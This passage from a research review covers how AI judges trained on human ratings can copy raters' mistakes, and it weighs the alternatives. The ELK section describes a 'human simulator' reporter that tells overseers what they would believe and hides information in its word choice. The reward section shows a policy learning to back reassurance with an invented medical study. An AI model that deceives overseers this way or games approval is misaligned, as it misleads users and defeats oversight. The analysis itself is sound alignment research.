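Researchers who simulate survey participants face the same problem. They create a "digital twin" by giving a language model a detailed profile of a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares twins with their originals in twelve experiments. One measured framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different words. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, but among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between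 a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The twins came fairly close to the average effect of the wording, but revealed almost nothing about how one person's answer would differ from another's.

The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, and the highest was 0.26. Statisticians can combine a twin's predictions with real answers to estimate an average more precisely, but this reduces the variance by at most the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.26 would reduce it by at most 6.7%, about as much as recruiting 7% more people. These twins used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. In a second test, newer models and fuller profiles improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

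### How well anyone can predict a person

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) tried to predict individual home buyers' choices. About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions of houses for sale. Yang gave GPT-4o mini some of each buyer's choices, with the buyer's written reasons, and had it predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

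The model's accuracy was above 50% for 79.2% of the buyers, but each buyer made so few choices that random guessing would also have passed 50% for many of them. The model favoured longer descriptions too much, and some buyers chose against the preferences they had stated earlier. Yang found no explainable pattern in more than half of the model's errors, and concludes that such predictions may be useful for preliminary checks but are too inaccurate to replace human evaluators.

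Newer models with much more information do better, at least on surveys. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The November 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model was right 60.4% of the time when given only a person's demographics, such as age, race and politics, and 72.8% of the time when given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

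When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Opus 5.5's score is 92% of that figure. Always giving the sample's most common answer would score 59.3%, or 75% of the same figure, so the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency.

However, a judge can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. Someone who picks one of two answers 80% of the time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time, but a judge that always predicts their more common answer can be right 80% of the time. So there may be more room for improvement than the retest suggests.

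The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to the population average. Such predictions keep the average error low but reveal little about the individual.

People find this difficult too, even with someone they know well. Doctors often ask a relative to act as a surrogate and decide for a patient who can't, and many expect the surrogate to choose as the patient would have. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 studies that tested whether surrogates could do this, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and the surrogates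 separately predicted their answers.

The surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63–72%), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They did better on situations involving the patient's current health (79%) than on those involving dementia (58%). A more recent review of dementia cases, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

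Some of these percentages are less impressive than they look. In a study of imagined strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18.

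Discussing a person's wishes beforehand doesn't seem to make surrogates much more accurate. The systematic review found no benefit from a single informal conversation, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that formal planning does little for accuracy either. One reason may be that surrogates mix in their own wishes. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

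The 68% isn't directly comparable to Yang's 61.6% or PersonaJudge's 58.1%, because the questions differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a judge to predict a rater's verdicts well after seeing eight of them.

### The case for recording

Supporters of recording can argue that people are entitled to their own standards. A reader who likes short answers doesn't have to justify this to the company that makes the chatbot. But most paid raters are judging answers meant for somebody else. The warfarin rater may be entitled to take a risk with their own health, but not with the health of a stranger, who may bleed as a result.

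The premise is more convincing when users rate answers to their own questions. Even then, users who are entitled to decide may not want their decisions predicted. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict what a patient wanted. Twenty-one supported the idea, but a common view was that surrogates should still determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use it because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than likely wishes.

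A second premise is that tastes differ. If no one length or tone suits everyone, a judge that decides for itself will impose one taste on everybody. But existing recording judges often do this too. A reward model trained on pooled labels can't distinguish raters who prefer short answers from those who prefer long ones, and PersonaJudge did little better than chance when a rater disagreed with the majority. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research showing that language models generally struggle even to predict when people will disagree. So the argument from taste supports a kind of judge that developers can't yet build reliably, except perhaps for users who supply a lot of information about themselves.

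The third premise is that a developer can check a record by asking the person. This is an advantage, since nobody can settle a dispute about what is good for someone so simply. The developer has to ask the person to choose again, because people often accept a false account of what they chose, as they did with Wu's swapped answers. The more serious problem is that asking the warfarin rater can only confirm that the rater prefers B, so a judge that has copied the rater's mistake passes the check.

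### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes how ordinary training could produce this copying even when the developer wants the truth. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to represent the trick somewhere in its calculations, but people watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

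The developers therefore train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases in which people know the answer. The reporter could become a *direct translator*, which puts what the model has inferred about the room into terms that people understand. Or it could become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

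The same two possibilities exist for a judge trained on raters' labels, if it knows pharmacology and can also predict what raters think.

| Question for the rater | Rater's label | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to take forty paracetamol tablets at once? | No | No | No |
| Is ibuprofen all right with warfarin? (with a pharmacist's note) | No | No | No |
| Is ibuprofen all right with warfarin? (without the note) | Yes | Yes | No |

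If the training data contains only questions like the first two, both judges fit it perfectly. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Testing on more questions of the same kind wouldn't help the developer tell them apart.

The third question makes this worse, because its label is wrong and only the human simulator reproduces it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, ten of them wrong in this way, and each judge gives 95% probability to its own answer and 5% to the other. Training reduces the loss, which here is the sum of −ln(probability given to the label). The human simulator's loss is 1,000 × 0.051, or about 51. The direct translator's is 990 × 0.051 + 10 × 3.0, or about 81. A 1% error rate raises the direct translator's loss by more than half, so training favours the human simulator.

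For a developer who wants a recording judge, none of this is a malfunction, because a human simulator is exactly what they ordered. The danger comes from using its predictions as a reward. Suppose the judge correctly predicts that 40% of raters would approve of the careful warfarin warning (A) and 60% of the cheerful reassurance (B). A third answer, C, gives the same reassurance but backs it up with an invented medical study, and 80% would approve of it. If the reward is the predicted approval, the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives these results:

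| Answer | Predicted approval | Share before training | After training (τ = 0.1) | After training (τ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct warning | 40% | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| B: cheerful reassurance | 60% | 29% | 63% | 34% |
| C: reassurance with invented study | 80% | 1% | 16% | 64% |

The answer with the invented study was a rare accident at first, but it became the policy's usual answer even though the judge predicted every rating correctly, so a more accurate recording judge would not have prevented this. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters also accepted more wrong answers after training had rewarded approval, though bugs may have exaggerated the effect. A direct translator that gave answer A a reward of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.1 would produce a policy that almost always gave the warning.

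One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person secretly tamper with the camera and then label what really happened, since that person knows what the viewers missed. For the drug questions, a pharmacist could provide the labels. A judge that simulated lay raters would then do badly in training. One that simulated a pharmacist would do well, but it would still give wrong answers where pharmacists are wrong and the model has the correct information.

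In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but had a counterexample to each of the main kinds of proposal. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the real situation changes, even if the camera shows the same thing. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the model's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person would find believable, so its answers would vary with the situation without being any more truthful. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, but a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check.

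These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. The centre looks for worst cases because it wants methods that will still work on AI systems far more capable than people. It also leaves open the possibility that direct translation is easier for a model to learn. On drug interactions, a developer can find out which kind of judge it has trained by testing the judge on questions that lay raters get wrong and pharmacists get right, but there is no such test for questions that no human can answer.

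## A judge that decides on the rater's behalf

In November 1774 Edmund Burke, newly elected to the British parliament for Bristol, told the city's voters that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Part of his reasoning was that members of parliament hear the evidence and the arguments, so it makes little sense for people hundreds of miles away, who have heard neither, to fix the decision in advance.

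On the warfarin question, a judge that decides on the rater's behalf is in Burke's position. It has learned pharmacology that the rater has not, so deferring to the rater helps neither the rater nor the person who will read the answer.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs Burke's speech with a warning from James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Bristol's voters could vote out a representative whose judgement they thought was poor. By 1780 Burke had supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in the city, and he withdrew from the election there because he was going to lose. Raters can't vote out an AI judge, and they usually don't learn how it ruled.

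### Four standards

Burke thought a representative should use his judgement for the good of the whole nation. The developer of a deciding judge also has to choose what purpose its judgement should serve, and has at least four options.

The most modest approach is for the judge to correct the rater's factual mistakes, leave what the rater cares about unchanged, and work out what the rater would then choose.

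Reflection goes further, because it can change what people care about as well as what they believe. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for an extremely capable AI. As Fulay and colleagues summarise it, the AI would follow the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky meant it for all of humanity, with the AI acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but a judge comparing two answers would apply it to a single rater.

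A judge could instead serve the rater's long-term interests, even if the rater would never come to agree. Or it could apply written principles that someone else chose, in which case the rater's wishes and interests count only if the principles mention them.

If the rater simply doesn't know that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, all four standards favour A, the correct warning, unless the written principles are very odd. The standards no longer all favour the same answer when the rater is already taking both drugs and would still prefer B, the cheerful reassurance, after reading a pharmacist's note.

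They also differ over the preference for short answers. Suppose a patient asks why people on warfarin need regular blood tests. A 40-word answer correctly explains that the tests show whether the dose is too high or too low. A 400-word answer adds that some foods, alcohol and antibiotics can change the result, and describes the signs of bleeding. The rater picks the short one.

| Standard | Rater doesn't know about the interaction | Rater knows, but wants reassurance | Rater likes short answers |
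|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected facts | A | B | Short |
| Reflection | A | Probably A | Hard to say |
| Long-term interests | A | A | Long, if the detail might prevent a bleed |
| Written principles | A, if they put truth first | A if they put truth first, B if they put warmth first | Whatever they prescribe about length |

Under the corrected-facts standard, the short answer wins because the rater's preference isn't based on a mistake. It would lose if the rater had skipped the long answer because they wrongly believed it was only padding. On reflection, some people would decide that they should read more about a drug they take every day, while others would decide that their time is better spent on other things.

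### Working out what the rater believed

A preference label mixes the rater's factual beliefs with the rater's values, so a judge has to separate the two to correct the beliefs without changing the values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes separating them by modelling what the rater believed when giving the feedback.

They give an example from 2017, when researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Taken at face value, their approval means they like the hand being in front of the ball. But if the developer knows the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, the same approval shows that they value grasping, and the developer can reward grasping in training instead.

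In Lang and Forré's theory, a rater judges behaviour by its features and cares about each feature to some degree:

rater's score = sum over features of (strength the rater believes the feature has × how much the rater cares about it)

The behaviour's real value to the rater still depends on how much the rater cares about each feature, but it uses each feature's actual strength instead of the strength the rater believes it has. Suppose the warfarin rater cares only about accuracy and friendliness.

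| Answer | Accuracy the rater believes it has | Actual accuracy | Friendliness | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct warning | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B: cheerful reassurance | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Let *a* be how much the rater cares about accuracy and *f* how much about friendliness. The scores give two equations, 0.2a + 0.5f = 3 and 0.8a + f = 10, whose solution is a = 10 and f = 2. With the actual accuracies, A is worth 10 + 1 = 11 to this rater and B is worth 2. The judge should pick A based on the rater's own values, even though the rater scored B far higher.

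A developer who assumed that the rater had seen the truth would instead fit the same scores with the equations a + 0.5f = 3 and f = 10, which give a = −2. This developer would conclude that the rater loves friendliness and slightly dislikes accuracy.

The method fails when the rater's beliefs don't vary in the right way. A rater might judge accuracy entirely by tone, so that the accuracy they believe an answer has always equals its friendliness. If this rater scores A at 6 and B at 12, the developer can learn only that a + f = 12. A is really better for the rater, by 11 to 2, if a = 10 and f = 2, but B is better, by 10 to 7, if a = 2 and f = 10. More scores from the same rater would not help as long as they judge accuracy by tone. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that the rater believes in span the combinations that can really occur. In this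 example, the developer would need some ratings of friendly answers that the rater knows to be false.

The theory assumes that the developer knows which features the rater thinks in and what the rater believes about each answer. Its main version also assumes that the rater gives exact scores instead of choosing between two answers. Lang and Forré say that nobody can model people's beliefs this precisely. They suggest using a richer model that doesn't have to match the rater's concepts, provided it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model could. The internal features of a large AI model might serve, if they can be translated into the rater's concepts. They present this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it in an experiment.

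The calculation also requires the actual accuracy of each answer. A judge that has learned to report what raters would believe (the human simulator from the previous section) would use 0.2 and 0.8 again, and so would choose B again.

Another risk is that a developer who is free to attribute any belief to raters can explain away any label. A rater might have chosen B because they thought it was true, or because they found it comforting and didn't care much about truth. The developer can test this by showing some raters the pharmacist's note. If most of them switch to A, their original choice was probably a mistake.

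### What the rater would want on reflection

There is no such quick test for reflection. A note can supply a missing fact in a minute, but the reflection standard depends on what a rater would want after thinking for as long as they needed, and no dataset contains labels from people who have done that. Developers already struggle to predict what a rater will say next week. It is harder to predict what the same rater would say after a year of reading and argument, and nobody will notice if the prediction is wrong.

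There may also be no single answer to predict if a person's conclusions depend on what they read first. Reflection may not lead people to agree, either. For example, the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study defended their conflicting scores. A judge that followed Yudkowsky and acted only where reflective people agree would often have to abstain on such questions.

Reflection is more useful when someone can do it. For instance, a judge could prefer an answer that mentions a consequence the user has probably overlooked, and leave the user to think about it.

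### A hundred invented voters

ChatGPT's users liked an update that flattered them. The long-term standard is attractive because a judge that weighed their interests over several years might have marked the flattery down. Fulay and colleagues see sycophancy as giving too much weight to what a user wants at the moment, but they tested the standard on votes instead of chatbot answers. They presented the study in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

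GPT-4o invented 100 American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents), each with a list of traits and a biography. One is Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old Democrat who works as a manager at a technology firm, goes to church and plays in a local football league. Four models, all long superseded, then voted on behalf of these people: GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and smaller Claude Haiku.

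Ten of the proposals were contested, such as increasing immigration, raising the minimum wage and providing universal healthcare. Experts largely agree on the other five, which concerned carbon emissions, genetically modified food, tariffs, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination for schoolchildren. Each proposal also had a version reworded to state the opposite position, so that a model that tended to agree with any proposal would contradict itself.

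For a delegate's vote, the researchers asked the model to predict how the person would vote. For a trustee's vote, the model scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for that person if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the two scores into a vote. The researchers also asked each model whether it supported the proposal, without reference to any voter, and called this answer the model's default.

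They used two formulas. The simpler one takes a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Suppose a model scores a yes vote 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote 60 and 50. With a weight of 0.8 on the short term, yes gets 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 and no gets 58, so the trustee votes no. With a short-term weight of 0.2, yes wins by 70 to 52, and the vote changes at a weight of 0.5.

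The other formula comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's work on how people value the future. The model scores six consecutive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, and each later period counts for less:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here α works in the opposite direction. When α is near 1, the distant future gets almost full weight, and when it is near 0, only the first five years count. If yes scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 and 80 over the six periods and no scores 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50, no wins by about 74 to 41 when α is 0.2, but yes wins by 360 to 315 when α is 1. The researchers' charts average both methods along a single α axis. This makes sense only if they reversed one of the scales, and they do not mention doing so.

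On contested proposals, the trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more like the models' own defaults:

| Model | Delegate's votes matching the default | Long-term trustee's votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The models' defaults tended to be liberal, so the votes of invented Republicans changed most. The models matched their own defaults on 19% of Republicans' contested votes as delegates and on nearly 62% as trustees, while the figure for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The shift was also large for voters earning under $50,000 (54% to 76%) and much smaller for those earning over $100,000 (73% to 78%).

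The trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view on the proposals where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts across all five topics rose from 68% to 87%. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose by 17 percentage points and Haiku's by 4.

GPT-4o mini's agreement fell, and its votes on the reworded proposals show why. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs about 97% of the time, but when the proposal was to keep them low, it voted for that every time. It also voted both to ban genetically modified food and to allow it. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to estimate people's interests reliably. Haiku also voted to ban such food 86% of the time while always voting to allow it, so the smaller models seem to have had some tendency to vote yes on any proposal. That tendency can't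 explain much of the larger models' shift. Sonnet's agreement with its own default on immigration rose whether the proposal was to increase immigration (59% to 77%) or to limit it (68% to 96%).

### Whose interests, and whose principles

Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift on contested proposals as the models' bias affecting the trustee's votes. One of their examples suggests a second explanation. Margaret Thompson is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports a daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 for her in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it.

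Margaret's vote changed because the trustee was asked a different question. A longer view doesn't explain the change, since Yes wins here whatever weight the formula gives to the future. The prompts define utility as benefit to the voter, which leaves no place for a vote on principle. Margaret may know that a pension would help her and still oppose it, in which case a judge that only corrected her facts would have no reason to change her vote.

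The models' defaults came from another question, whether the proposal would benefit society as a whole. When a trustee agrees with the default, the experiment cannot show whether the model projected its political leaning onto the voter or correctly judged that pensions and free healthcare help people who are poor and ill.

A language model invented Margaret and the other voters, and language models then guessed their votes and estimated their interests, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted well or the trustees served anyone's interests. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the work with real people. The votes also concerned American public policy, and nobody trained a model on the results. It remains to be tested whether a judge of chatbot answers would show the same pattern and whether training would then amplify it. Still, the study gives developers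 good reason to compare a deciding judge's verdicts with its default opinions before trusting it with contested questions.

### Judging by written principles

A developer can write down what a good answer is instead of guessing at the rater's interests. Anthropic's Constitutional AI established this approach in 2022. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the judge receives a prompt, two answers and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and indicates which answer fits the principle better. The developers then train a reward model on these choices, as in other RLAIF. Anthropic used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

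Because the principle is drawn at random, whoever writes the list influences the labels through the number of principles they include about each value, which is easy to overlook. Suppose twelve of sixteen principles favour the warfarin warning, perhaps because they mention danger or honesty, and four favour the cheerful answer because they mention warmth. If the judge is certain each time, the warning gets 75% of the labels and the reward model learns to score it 1.1 higher. Adding eight more principles about warmth would make the two scores equal, without anyone having decided that warmth matters as much as safety.

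Later methods give the judge more guidance. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, the judge receives the company's safety rules for the relevant kind of request, and the model being trained learns to reason about those rules before it answers. Caputo discusses researchers who have tried having a model reason by analogy from collections of decided cases.

Caputo also uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's explanation of why nobody can write rules that settle every future case. Rule-makers have "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Someone who writes "prefer the more truthful answer" may not have foreseen an answer in which every sentence is true but the bleeding risk is missing. They also won't have decided how much truth to give up for brevity, because the choice had never come up. In such cases, a judge with written principles has to fall back on one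 of the other standards or on its own defaults.

The public can help choose the principles, even though the rater does not. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's existing principles, and the company changed some of those they disagreed with. The survey provides evidence of what people think, but OpenAI still decided how to respond.

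### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Those principles are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It covers chatbots and agents rather than judges, but a judge that grades answers against it has to adopt its view of when a user's wishes count.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what is left.

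*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, contains the passages most relevant to a judge that decides on the rater's behalf. OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally, aims for immediate approval, or privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, consequences they have overlooked, or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

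OpenAI therefore uses corrected facts and reflection to guide what a model should mention, and leaves the decision to the user. It is even stricter about interests. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip to London with a limit of $4,000 may not exceed it, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

In another example, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. If the order is cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The dispute is over whether the model should follow the rule the user made calmly or what they want now, and OpenAI chooses the latter, after a reminder.

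On style, OpenAI comes close to asking for a record of the user's preferences. It removed most of its detailed style guidance because, as Infobae reports, it thinks style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and the context. A judge applying this would pick the short answer for the rater who likes short answers, at least if the rater is also the user. But OpenAI doesn't want facts slanted to suit a user's preferences. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. On the warfarin question, the Spec's requirements to be honest and to minimise harm both favour A.

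These are OpenAI's aims, and the company admits in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that its current models don't yet fully meet them.

Anthropic has replaced its early list of principles with a long essay. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to look for the goal behind a request and any standards the person hasn't mentioned. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and consider their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests without being paternalistic. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude healthy if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code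 may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it.

Both companies' written principles direct the model to the user's own intentions, reflection or interests. Anthropic is more explicit about long-term interests, and OpenAI puts more weight on leaving the choice with the user. A judge that works from either document must still exercise judgement about the individual user, and can misjudge what that user believes or wants.

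A chatbot can ask the user about the cake, but a judge comparing two finished answers usually has nobody to ask. The judge can still reward an answer that asks the user, or one that explains a risk and leaves the user to decide.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a deciding judge seems to do this when it replaces the rater's B with an A. Fulay and colleagues warn that if AI systems generally behaved like trustees, people might lose some autonomy, and a few companies would gain a great deal of power over decisions. If those companies' models shared the same defaults, one view could replace many people's different views.

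The best reply comes from John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagined a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn them. Mill argued that someone may seize them and turn them back without violating their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and they do not desire to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, he thought one should only warn them and let them decide.

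The warfarin rater doesn't want a haemorrhage, just as Mill's traveller doesn't want to drown, so correcting the label serves what the rater wants, provided that the judge really does know more. The correction also restrains no one, because answer A is a warning, and a patient who reads it can still take the ibuprofen. If the patient reads B instead, they lose the chance to make an informed choice, so in this case the recording judge damages people's autonomy more than the deciding judge does.

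The rater who knows the risk and wants reassurance anyway is a harder case. Mill would let this person choose for themselves, but their label will train a model that answers other people. A developer who refuses to train on that label is protecting those people, so the refusal isn't paternalism towards the rater.

Mill's reply doesn't justify a judge that overrides tastes or principles. The reader who likes short answers isn't mistaken about anything, and as far as anyone can tell, Margaret Thompson isn't either. A judge that gives her the pension for her own good is paternalistic in the full sense, and a better estimate of her long-term utility wouldn't change that. This is a strong reason to prefer the corrected-facts standard wherever a judge can apply it, and to let the rater's choice stand when it isn't based on a mistake.

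But somebody has to decide which disagreements are mistakes. Fulay and colleagues sorted their proposals into contested and settled ones before any model voted. A judge in a training pipeline gets no such list, so it would have to sort them using the same defaults that skewed the contested votes. The drug interaction is easy to classify. Whether a patient on warfarin should read 400 words about blood tests depends partly on how much that patient wants to know, even though it also looks like a medical question.

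## Whether a judge can outdo the people it learned from

A judge that decides on the raters' behalf has to be right in the cases where they are wrong. It has a good chance of doing this on drug interactions, because it learned pharmacology before it saw any ratings. But if its developer then trains it on raters' labels, it may learn their mistakes along with their standards. Researchers have tried training judges on flawed labels in the hope that the judges would avoid some of the mistakes in them. They have also tried using no raters' labels and relying on what the model has already learned.

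### A student that beats its teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small language model as a stand-in for human raters. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The larger model usually ended up more accurate than the small one, a result the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. Their explanation is that the larger model already has most of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to show it which task to do.

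They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 70%, but the student would have scored 80% if trained on correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions.

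The student did much worse on the task closest to judging chatbot answers. As a reward model for ChatGPT, it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "correct" labels were human preferences, so even recovering the whole gap would only have shown that the student could predict what raters choose.

The students also copied some mistakes, since they often agreed with their teachers more frequently than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 85, they must share a wrong answer on at least 15, which is half of the teacher's mistakes. When a student reward model was far stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

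Burns and colleagues warn that a language model may copy human mistakes more easily than those of a smaller model. Little in its training would teach it how a smaller model goes wrong, but its training text is full of what people believe. It could therefore become a human simulator, which predicts what people would say, mistakes included.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out conditions under which a student must beat its teacher. Their theorem uses the *misfit*, which is how far the student's predictions end up from the teacher's labels. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, summarise this and later results in one formula:

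student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Here ε corrects for the ways a real case falls short of the ideal. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.30 − (0.12 − 0.03) = 0.21. If ε were 0.15, the bound would be 0.33, so the student might be worse than its teacher.

In the original theorem ε is zero, but only under strong assumptions. The task must be to predict numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference. Of all the functions the student can learn, it must find the one that best fits the teacher's labels. Those functions must form a convex set, meaning that the student can also learn any weighted average of two of them. The correct function must also be in the set, a condition researchers call realisability.

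As an example without realisability, suppose a teacher scores two answers 3 and 4. The student can learn any score for the first answer but always gives the second a 0, so its closest fit is 3 and 0. The misfit, measured as the sum of squared differences, is 16.

| Correct scores | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 0 and 4 | 9 | 25 | 16 |

In the first row, the student improves on the teacher by exactly the misfit. In the second, the student differs from the teacher by the same amount, but it replaces a score that the teacher had right. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. When a good model taught a poor one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. So a developer who knows only that a judge often disagrees with its raters can't tell whether the judge is better or worse than they are.

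Students tend to gain less on real tasks than in the ideal case. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) reports that on language and image tasks, students gained more when the misfit was larger, but consistently gained less than the misfit. One reason is that the strong models made errors even when trained on correct labels, so realisability did not hold.

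Xu and colleagues dropped convexity and realisability by averaging over the many ways that training could have turned out. In their version, ε disappears if the student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. The student's gain then comes entirely from smoothing out the differences between those teachers. This should help with careless labels, but not with a mistake that every possible teacher makes.

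### Which mistakes get passed on

Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. The student inherits the mistakes it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent the teachers' largest mistakes, and 6 if it can.

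Applied to raters, this suggests that the worst mistakes are the most likely to carry over to the judge. A capable judge can easily represent the rule that confident answers are true, so it may well learn that rule from raters who follow it. A tired rater's slips are easier to filter out because they follow no rule.

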